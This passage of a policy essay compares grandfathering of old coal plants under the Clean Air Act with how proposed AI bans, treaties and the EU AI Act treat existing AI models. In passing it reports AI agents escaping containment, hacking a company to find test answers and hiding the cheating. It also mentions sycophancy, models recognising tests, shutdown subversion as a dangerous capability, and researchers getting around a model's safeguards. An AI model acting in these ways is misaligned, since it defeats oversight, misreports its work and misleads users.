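The numbers are less certain than the mechanism. The $33 million estimate has a standard error of $19 million, so it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Ryan inferred entry costs from behaviour, so anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 would appear in the model as a higher cost of entry. Imports may have had this effect, since they nearly doubled between 1990 and 1998. The estimated increase in entry costs, about $40 million, is at least four times what the industry expected certification to cost. The simulation also assumes that demand does not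 grow.

Ryan's study tests a related rule, not the exemption for old plants. Because NSR applied to cement plants unchanged throughout the period, he did not model its effects. But the certification requirement also applied only to newcomers, and his results show that even a modest difference in treatment can be worth money to incumbents in a market with few firms.

### Payments from new plants to old ones

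New plants in polluted areas generally have to buy emission offsets from existing ones. Varadarajan traces the requirement to a 1976 EPA ruling and says it made newcomers pay to cut pollution from old plants. An incumbent that had never had to control its emissions could therefore charge a competitor for the reductions.

The requirement has created hundreds of small offset markets, one for each pollutant and area. Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, used the prices in these markets to estimate what it costs to reduce pollution. In an earlier version, Shapiro and Walker (2020) found that for most regions and pollutants, the benefit of removing another ton was more than ten times the average offset price. In at least one market, the benefit was lower than the price.

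The seller's profit on an offset is its price minus the cost of cutting the emissions. Suppose offsets sell for $10,000 a ton and an old factory can cut its first 100 tons for $2,000 each. It earns $800,000 on those tons. If the next ton costs $10,000 to cut, it earns nothing on that one. Total profits therefore depend on how many tons incumbents can cut cheaply, which we can't work out from prices alone.

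Shapiro and Walker tested whether pollution rules are too lenient, rather than whether they protect incumbents. They found that newcomers pay incumbents directly, but the payment is usually small compared with the harm from the pollution. The barrier may be higher than the price suggests, because a newcomer must first find a seller in the right area, and that seller may be a competitor.

### Lobbying to keep the exemption

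Utilities worked to keep the exemption. In 1998, two Senate bills to end it failed against opposition from power companies and their allies in Congress. *Bush Appointees Gut Air Quality Rule and Give Congress False Information* (2003), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a similar effort over the modification rule. According to the group, utilities that EPA was suing were among the earliest donors to Bush's 2000 campaign, and the electric utility industry as a whole gave $4.8 million. Representatives of the sued utilities then joined Bush's transition team for the Department of Energy and had extensive access to Vice President Dick Cheney's task force on energy policy. In 2001 the task force recommended that EPA reconsider the rules behind the lawsuits, and in 2003 the agency loosened them.

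This sequence is consistent with owners buying influence, but it does not prove that the donations changed the policy. An administration that favoured coal and disliked regulation might have loosened the rule anyway, and utilities had many other reasons to support the administration. Public Citizen was also campaigning against the change, and its claim that the new rules neutralized the lawsuits proved wrong. The donations totalled only about an eighth of the gain that Lange and Linn estimated for a single average boiler.

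Varadarajan thinks lobbying alone is too simple an explanation for the exemption's survival. She argues that lawmakers in 1970 also worried that strict rules for existing plants might count as taking private property without compensation, and that this argument still influenced Congress thirty years later.

The lobbying is good evidence that owners expected to lose money if the exemption ended. It also suggests that they did not count on recovering the full cost of new equipment from customers, since a utility sure of doing so would have had less reason to resist. But the lobbying does not show that owners wanted to keep rivals out, because even a utility with no competitors would lobby to avoid a $250 million retrofit. Showing that would require evidence that owners pressed for strict rules on new plants as well as lenient rules on their own. Hsu attributes both aims to the industry, but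 the donations and defeated bills are evidence only that it wanted lenient rules for existing plants.

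## How AI bans and AI laws treat systems that already exist

A law that restricts new AI systems can leave existing ones alone, give them extra time to comply, hold them to the new rule at once or force their withdrawal. Congress took roughly the first approach with existing coal plants. Recent AI bills, treaty drafts and laws include examples of all four, and some combine several.

### Pauses that apply only to what comes next

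The best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, asked AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. This limit would have left GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, on the market. A later statement, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on "the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes both documents in its findings and takes a similar approach to data centers.

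Senator Bernie Sanders introduced this bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. It would halt the "construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers" until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the local effects of data centres, and expressly ended the moratorium. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or server racks that draw a very large amount of power.

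The owner of a finished centre could keep running it. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each centre's finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise and wages, and could inspect sites, but could not close a centre because of what its operator was doing with AI. ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, objects that companies could still build dangerous systems in the centres they already have. The moratorium's text supports this objection, because it would not stop a company from training a new frontier model on existing hardware.

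Existing centres would also be exempt from some of the rules that followed the moratorium. Under the bill, later laws must require centres to have local approval and union jobs, receive no subsidies, and avoid raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment. But these standards need apply only to centres "built or upgraded after the termination of the moratorium". Owners of existing centres could avoid them indefinitely by never upgrading, just as owners of unmodified coal plants could avoid the federal limits on new plants.

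The bill does not define "upgrading". Its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably count as upgrading. Replacing a failed chip with an identical one might not, and a newer chip that fits the same slot would be harder to classify. EPA and the utilities spent decades arguing over a similar question about boiler tubes.

Two other provisions would have little effect on what already exists. One of the laws the bill requires must have the government review AI products "before those products are released". That law would not have to cover products already on sale, though Congress could include them. The bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, along with re-exports and transfers within those countries. Hardware already installed there could keep running as long as nobody moved or sold it.

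### Limits on training

In their November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that directly restricts AI training. They want to stop AI from becoming more capable while preserving access to current applications.

The draft treaty would require countries to prevent any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, or calculations performed by a computer. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the initial, most expensive stage. Neither limit would require a company to withdraw a model it had trained before the treaty.

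Suppose a company had trained a model with 10^26 operations before the treaty took effect. No competitor could legally use more than a hundredth of that on a new model. The company could improve its own model, but only with runs of up to a thousandth of the original computation. In the coal industry, this would be like keeping the large old plants, allowing small repairs to them, and limiting every new plant to 1 percent of their size.

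The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect. Better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation, so a newcomer might eventually catch up. The draft would also restrict research into such methods. That restriction makes sense if the aim is to stop progress, but it would close the newcomer's most likely route to competing with the exempt models.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a looser limit of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. No model was known to have reached the training limit at the time, so existing models needed no exemption. The limit on running speed would apply to old and new models alike, because it depends on how much computation a model uses when it runs. It would also restrict giving a finished model more computation for each answer, one kind of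 post-release upgrade that training limits miss.

Under *A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in 2024, a developer would need a licence to train a model above a set size, and anyone who wanted to greatly improve a licensed model's abilities for a new application would need another. The second licence resembles the modification rule for power plants, except that a modified plant loses an exemption, while the model would already have been licensed once.

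### Extra time under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats existing systems in three ways. Its bans on certain practices, such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos, have applied to every system, old or new, since February 2, 2025. A company whose product did one of these things had to change or withdraw it.

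Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required any company that releases a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Article 111 gives companies that released a model before that date until August 2, 2027, to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cutoff, which suggests that it did not think two extra years to comply were worth an earlier launch.

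In July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, issued guidelines that made the 2027 deadline easier to meet. Developers do not have to retrain older models to undo past choices where that is impossible. They can also omit information about training data that they no longer have or that would be disproportionately difficult to recover, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. The guidelines allow for the higher cost of bringing an old product up to a new standard, as Shavell's argument about scrubbers does. But unlike the exemption for coal plants, they excuse developers only from the parts of the standard that are hard to meet.

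The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems most resemble the Clean Air Act's grandfathering. These systems include ones that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or grade exams. The rules apply to older systems only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if unchanged, but the exemption for other unchanged systems has no end date.

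The cutoff for high-risk systems was originally August 2, 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the main requirements to December 2, 2027, for most stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The delay was meant to give companies more time to comply, but because the cutoff moved too, it also gave them more time to release products that may never have to meet the requirements.

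When the Commission proposed these amendments, it explained that a company that had sold one unit of a system before the cutoff could keep selling identical units afterwards. The exemption therefore covers a design rather than a single unit. By contrast, an exempt coal plant could last longer than expected, but its owner could not build more plants under the old rules.

### When a changed system counts as new

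The AI Act's preamble equates a "significant change" in an older high-risk system with the Act's concept of a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition suits systems that have passed an assessment, but an exempt system may never have had one, so regulators may have no approved plan to compare the change with. They will probably have to judge whether the change gives the system a new purpose or makes it riskier, and companies will be able to dispute those judgments.

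The Commission's guidelines set a numerical test for general-purpose models, but only for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it instead uses a third of the threshold at which the Act's rules begin. That threshold is 10^25 operations for the most powerful models and 10^23 for others. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

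This test measures the computation used to modify a model and ignores how much the model's capabilities change. A modification that used a tenth of the original computation could make a model much better at finding security flaws, but the result would not count as a new model. The spending threshold in EPA's Equipment Replacement Provision had a similar weakness.

A developer that upgrades its own model faces no such threshold. The guidelines treat all its work on the model after the first large training run begins, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that released a model in July 2025 and kept improving it could argue that the improved version still has until August 2027 to comply. Under an equivalent rule for power plants, Duke could have replaced every tube in a boiler without the plant counting as new.

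The Commission's approach also has the advantage that a developer's duties continue through each update, even one the company calls a minor revision, because the upgraded version is still the same model. The loophole for older models is also temporary. After August 2027, they must meet the same requirements even if unchanged, so it will matter much less whether a version is old or new.

### A ban that depends on what a system can do

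Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

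The pause, which drew much of the coverage, would by itself largely spare existing products. It would begin immediately and cover work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Until then, a company could presumably keep selling a finished model, though it would probably have to stop training it further. Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, so a company could not avoid the requirement by ending development and selling only its old models.

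The permanent ban is much harder on existing models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill's introduction, defined superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. The power plant rule applied to an old plant only after its owner changed it, whereas this definition would cover a model that could easily be changed to reach that level, even if no one had done so. A company that held back an easy upgrade and argued that its current version was legal would therefore be taking a risk.

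The bill as introduced appears to set a higher threshold. Stan describes a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A company could more easily argue that its current models don't meet that threshold than that they can't match people across a broad range of tasks.

But the ban also covers systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes another: "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research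 and development. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. Because the ban covers possession, existing systems would not be grandfathered, and a company would break the law by keeping a copy of such a model it had trained years earlier.

| Part of the bill | What it covers | Likely effect on a model already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems better than humans in most domains, or able to disempower humanity | Withdrawal if the model qualifies |
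| Ban on precursor traits | Systems with any one of six traits | Withdrawal if the model has one |
| Pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Sales continue, but further training probably stops |
| Charter | Companies that build or sell advanced AI | Sales require a charter once the pause ends |

Reason argues that the ban on precursor traits would outlaw today's frontier models, and its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors. When they announced the bill, they wrote that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both are listed traits. Sanders had already cited a safety exercise in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment,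 and tried to hide their cheating.

Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that the word "automate" needs no such qualifier.

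A company could reply that automating many research tasks is different from automating the whole research process. The bill's wording leaves this open, and a sympathetic department might read it narrowly. The trait of deceiving humans would be harder to avoid, because even ordinary chatbots can mislead people. Much would depend on how the department tested for it. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, so a company that kept selling a model without checking for these traits would be taking a serious risk.

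Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. His statement is consistent with Reason's interpretation, since many specialised systems have none of the listed traits, but it gives owners of frontier models little reassurance.

The sponsors' earlier summary described an alternative to withdrawal. The new agency would supervise both the destruction of superintelligent systems and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model on sale by removing the dangerous capability, as the owner of a coal plant could keep it open by adding a scrubber. Users would not suddenly lose service, provided the developer could show that the capability was gone.

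Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Banning only this practice could leave existing models available for other work. But when asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it. If a shorter bill copied that bill's ban on systems that can automate research, it could still remove the leading models from the market.

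### Approval that a government can refuse or withdraw

A licensing law can cover old models without banning them. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley of Missouri in September 2025, would prohibit anyone from deploying an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a federal evaluation programme. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system, so a company could not avoid the requirement by buying a finished model. Continuing to offer an older model would probably count as deployment, in which case its owner would have to submit it for evaluation just as it would a new one.

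A law that requires approval "before deployment" can easily exempt systems that are already deployed. Roll Call reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would also require final approval before an advanced system's public release. Without the additional charter for sellers, a model released before the law took effect might never need approval.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block or revoke a model's deployment. The power to revoke would cover existing models. Officials could withdraw a dangerous model without showing that its owner had modified it, and safe models could stay on sale. But a model would remain available until officials acted, so the result would depend on their willingness to take a popular product away from its users. EPA could end a modified coal plant's exemption, but for years it hardly used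 that power.

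## Would exempt AI models stay in use longer and pose more risk?

Old coal plants did lasting harm because they were dirtier than new ones, could run for decades and often stayed exempt while their owners rebuilt them. AI models fit this pattern only in part. Developers normally withdraw a model within two or three years, and its successor may be more dangerous. But a model doesn't wear out, and its owner can improve it far beyond its original abilities.

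### How long developers offer a model

Anthropic's public schedule, *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI's equivalent page list when each company ends access to a model through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The table measures each version's lifetime from the date in its name, which can differ from the launch date by weeks or a few months.

| Model | Version date | End of API access | Months |
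|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |

In early December 2026, the three OpenAI shutdowns were still a few days or weeks away. Anthropic tells users that a model is usually deprecated, meaning its withdrawal is formally announced, about a year after release.

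Consumers can lose access to a model much sooner than software developers do. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after their version date. Developers can use GPT-5.1 through the API until April 2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI both retire models to concentrate on newer ones, and neither claimed that its old models had stopped working. Anthropic's schedule cites the need for capacity for new releases, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* adds the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it said that retiring models lets it focus on improving the ones most people use.

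### Why a ban would extend a model's life

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. The weights don't change with use, and a copy is as good as the original. The chips that run the model wear out, but the owner can move the weights to new chips, which usually do the same work for less money.

Owners retire a boiler once rising maintenance costs use up its revenue, whereas companies retire an AI model because customers leave for better models or because its chips would earn more running a newer one. Suppose a model brings in 100 a year at launch and costs 30 a year to run, and its revenue halves every year as better models appear. It stops covering its costs after about 21 months, which is close to the real lifetimes in the table. If a ban kept better models off the market and revenue held steady, the model would never stop covering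 its costs.

Companies would still have reasons to retire some exempt models. A model's knowledge of the world goes out of date, although further training or access to a search engine can partly fix this. Exempt models would also compete with each other. Anthropic listed 16 active models in early December 2026, and under a ban it would have little reason to keep them all. It would probably keep the most capable ones and a few that are cheap to run. The models that stayed in use longest would then include the most powerful ones on sale when the ban began.

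How much longer exempt models stayed in use would depend mostly on the length of the ban. A six-month pause might add six months to a model's life. Under a ten-year ban, a model that would otherwise have lasted 14 months could stay on sale for all ten years, a much larger proportional increase than anyone has estimated for coal boilers.

An exempt model could also spread because, unlike a boiler, it can be copied. A boiler can run for at most 8,760 hours a year, so owners who used their exempt plants more heavily soon reached a limit. Owners of a model can run as many copies as their chips can support. A ban on new models would not prevent this unless it also restricted data centres.

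Retiring a model is also much easier to reverse than demolishing a power station. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A company that has published a model's weights cannot retire the model at all, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

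### When users resist or governments intervene

Users have already delayed one model's retirement after its replacement launched. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

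OpenAI adjusted the personality of its next models in response and finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that can be a large number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were in revolt again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

People had criticized one version of GPT-4o as almost sycophantic because it agreed with users so readily. According to VentureBeat, one critic saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of this problem, because GPT-4o catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. A model's flaws can therefore be part of why users want to keep it. A small minority of users won a six-month delay in retiring GPT-4o. Under a ban, OpenAI would have had no GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 to offer them,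 and many more people would have had reason to object.

A government can remove a model much faster. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

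The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added a new safeguard, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of US organisations.

The case shows that officials can withdraw a leading model within hours, but withdrawing a long-exempt model would be harder. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and they could go back to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. Ten years into a ban, hospitals, banks and software companies might have built their work around an exempt model and have nothing better to switch to.

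The order also treated older models more leniently than newer ones. By Anthropic's account, the government removed Fable 5 because of what the report had described. The company tested several older, less capable models that were on sale, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same thing. The government may have had other concerns about Fable 5, but its letter gave no details, and almost everything public about the dispute comes from Anthropic.

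### Whether a newer model is more dangerous

Running old boilers for longer added pollution because they displaced cleaner ones. But people who want to ban frontier models expect the next generation to be more dangerous than the current one. If they are right, running an exempt model in place of a newer one would reduce risk, and keeping old models in use would be part of the ban's purpose.

This is a good reply to anyone who uses the coal plants to argue against any ban. It is a weaker defence of the exemption, because a government could ban new models and also regulate old ones.

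A ban would keep risk higher than necessary if it blocked replacements that are safer but no more capable. Suppose an exempt model poses a risk of 1 a year, a more capable successor would pose a risk of 3, and a new model with the exempt model's abilities but better safeguards would pose a risk of 0.5. Without a ban, the successor takes over and the yearly risk rises to 3. A ban on all new models holds it at 1, which is much better than no ban but twice the risk under a ban that allows safer, equally capable replacements.

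A limit on computation could easily have this effect. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a company that had used 10^26 operations to train a model and later found a fault in its training could not train a replacement with the same amount of computation, even if the new model would be safer and no more capable. It would have to repair the old model within the treaty's tighter limit on further training, or find a training method that needed a hundredth of the computation.

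The exemption also matters if the exempt models are the riskiest legal ones. After a ban, they may account for most of the risk from legal AI, much as old plants became the main concern once new ones had scrubbers. If a government bans new models because current ones are already close to a dangerous level of ability, it would have little reason to exempt the current ones.

The most capable exempt model might be one the public has never used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, describes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. All three would be exempt if the exemption covered models already trained, but not if it covered only deployed models.

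### Safeguards and behaviour

Both companies' retirement schedules describe replacement models as "safer and more capable". The most detailed support for the safety claim is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which reports that the company's own teams, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before release. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model.

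The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block harmful requests or answers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. Two products with the same weights can pose quite different risks. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

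Stronger safeguards do not necessarily mean lower risk, because the newer model may also be more capable. Anthropic claimed that the safeguards on Fable 5, a more capable model, made its risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". If so, replacing an older model with Fable 5 would leave the risk roughly unchanged, whereas a new coal plant with a scrubber is much cleaner than the plant it replaces.

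Anthropic made these claims while it was trying to get its product back on the market. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes the claim more credible, but this is Anthropic's account of the researchers' view, and it doesn't compare the risks of old and new models.

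Safeguards against misuse also do little to show how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Some developers expect newer models to be harder to check. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects the main methods of auditing models to keep getting less effective and models to get better at recognizing tests. A newer model could then do better on safety tests without being safer. An older model that millions of people have used for years at least has a longer record, as the complaints about GPT-4o show.

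The evidence supports the coal analogy only for safeguards, and most of that evidence comes from one company. It does not show whether a typical new model poses more or less risk overall than the one it replaces.

Adding safeguards to an old model can be much cheaper than adding a scrubber to an old plant. After the June order, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier and add it to a model that was already on sale. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also rejects more harmless requests during routine programming. A developer could probably add similar filters to its older models too. High retrofit costs were the best argument for exempting the coal plants, but they are a much weaker argument for exempting models from rules on filters and monitoring. Faults that training has built into a model's weights can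 be harder to fix.

### How much a model can improve after release

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems, and the developer's software rewards good results. A company can do more reinforcement learning after releasing a model, and could still do so if a ban on new models allowed further training of existing ones.

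Recent data show how much the second stage can add. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and compared it with an index of overall capability.

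OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, released less than a year apart, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 to improve through more pretraining, using about ten times as much as for its predecessors, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. More pretraining was thus associated with a 10-point gain over GPT-4o, compared with 22 points for a different second stage of training.

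The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's models, with Claude Sonnet rising from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 while its loss hardly changed.

These figures are a rough guide to how much a company could gain without better pretraining. They compare models that developers released as separate products, rather than tracking one set of weights through its upgrades. Two models can have the same pretraining loss without sharing a pretrained base.

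Part of the gain comes from using more computation for each answer. Models such as o1 and o3 learn to work through a problem at length before they reply, and an owner can often improve the results further by letting the same model reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and credited these reasoning models. Tools can also help, because a model that can run code and read the results can correct mistakes it would otherwise miss. The index scores don't separate the effect of tools from that of training, because developers usually improve both together.

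If a government had banned new pretraining in 2023 but exempted GPT-4 and allowed upgrades to it, the ban might have had little effect for the next two years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. He attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

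The same ban would have more effect now. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a trend to the figures for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of data from its own code, and Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. If the acceleration is real, new pretraining now contributes much more to progress than it did in 2024, and an exempt model that could only receive upgrades would fall further behind the new models that could have been trained without the ban.

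The owner of an exempt model could keep improving it within a fixed limit on computation as researchers found better training methods. Kaplan writes that such methods, rather than more computation, have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for the research that finds them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so Senator Hawley's proposed threshold of more than 10^26 would have missed them.

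Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, simulated settings where a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A ban that exempted old models and didn't restrict upgrades to them would create the same incentive, because reinforcement learning would be the one kind of training still open to companies.

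These upgrades resemble Duke Energy's replacement of its boiler tubes set by set, since no single step looks like building a new system. But Duke's work mostly let old units run as reliably as they once had, without raising their maximum hourly emissions. Further training can give a model abilities it lacked when it became exempt, so in this respect the problem is worse for AI than for coal plants.

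### Adding up ten years of risk

An invented example shows how upgrades and the length of an exemption interact. Suppose an exempt model poses a risk of 1 in its first year, and upgrades raise that by 20 percent a year. If r is the first year's risk, g the growth rate and n the number of years, the total is:

R = r × [(1 + g)ⁿ − 1] / g

For ten years this gives (6.19 − 1) / 0.2, or about 26.

| Treatment of the exempt model | Risk in year 10 | Total over ten years |
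|---|---|---|
| Exempt throughout, upgrades allowed | 5.2 | 26 |
| Exempt throughout, frozen | 1 | 10 |
| Upgrades allowed, exemption ends after two years | 0 | 2.2 |

Half of the ten-year total of 26 comes from the last three years. Freezing the model, so that it gets no upgrades, therefore matters more the longer the exemption lasts. It lowers the total only from 2.2 to 2 over two years, but by more than 60 percent over ten.

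All of these totals could still be lower than the risk without a ban. If new models replaced old ones freely and risk grew 50 percent a year, the ten-year total would be about 113. Even the exemption with upgrades, the worst of the three options in the table, would then prevent more than three-quarters of that risk.

The 20 percent is an assumption, not an estimate, because nobody knows how to convert points on a capability index into risk. The gains from further training of one model may also shrink over time. If they do, risk would grow more slowly in the later years, which contribute most to the total.

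The example also leaves out better defences. Software companies fix vulnerabilities, developers improve their filters, and governments learn what to watch for. If defences reduced the risk by 10 percent each year, the upgraded model's yearly risk would grow by only 8 percent and its ten-year total would be about 14. If they reduced it by 20 percent each year, the total would be about 8. That is less than the frozen model's 10 in the table, but the same defences would reduce the frozen model's total to about 4.5.

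The risk from a frozen model could also rise. Anthropic expects people to eventually find broad ways around any current model's safeguards, and they have more time to look the longer a model stays unchanged. A freeze that prevented developers from updating filters would make this worse. The frozen model in the example is therefore best understood as one whose abilities stay fixed while its owner keeps repairing its safeguards.

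Adding up yearly risks is accurate only when the risks are small. If each unit is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, the upgraded model's ten-year chance is about 23 percent, not 26, because the sum counts a decade with catastrophes in two different years twice. The correction barely affects the other two cases.

Ending the exemption eliminates the risk only if people stop using such models. Some users would switch to weaker, legal models, and others might turn to foreign services or illegal copies with no safeguards.

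The largest omission is the benefit of using the models. Suppose this benefit is worth 3 in the first year, in the same units as the risk, and also grows by 20 percent a year with upgrades. After subtracting the risk, the upgraded model is worth about 52 over ten years, the frozen model 20 and the two-year exemption 4.4, which reverses the order in the table. A government that had banned new models because it feared an irreversible catastrophe would probably reject this calculation, since ordinary benefits cannot make up for such a loss. But it would have to explain why the same fear did not apply to the models it had exempted.

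## Would an exemption protect the leading AI companies?

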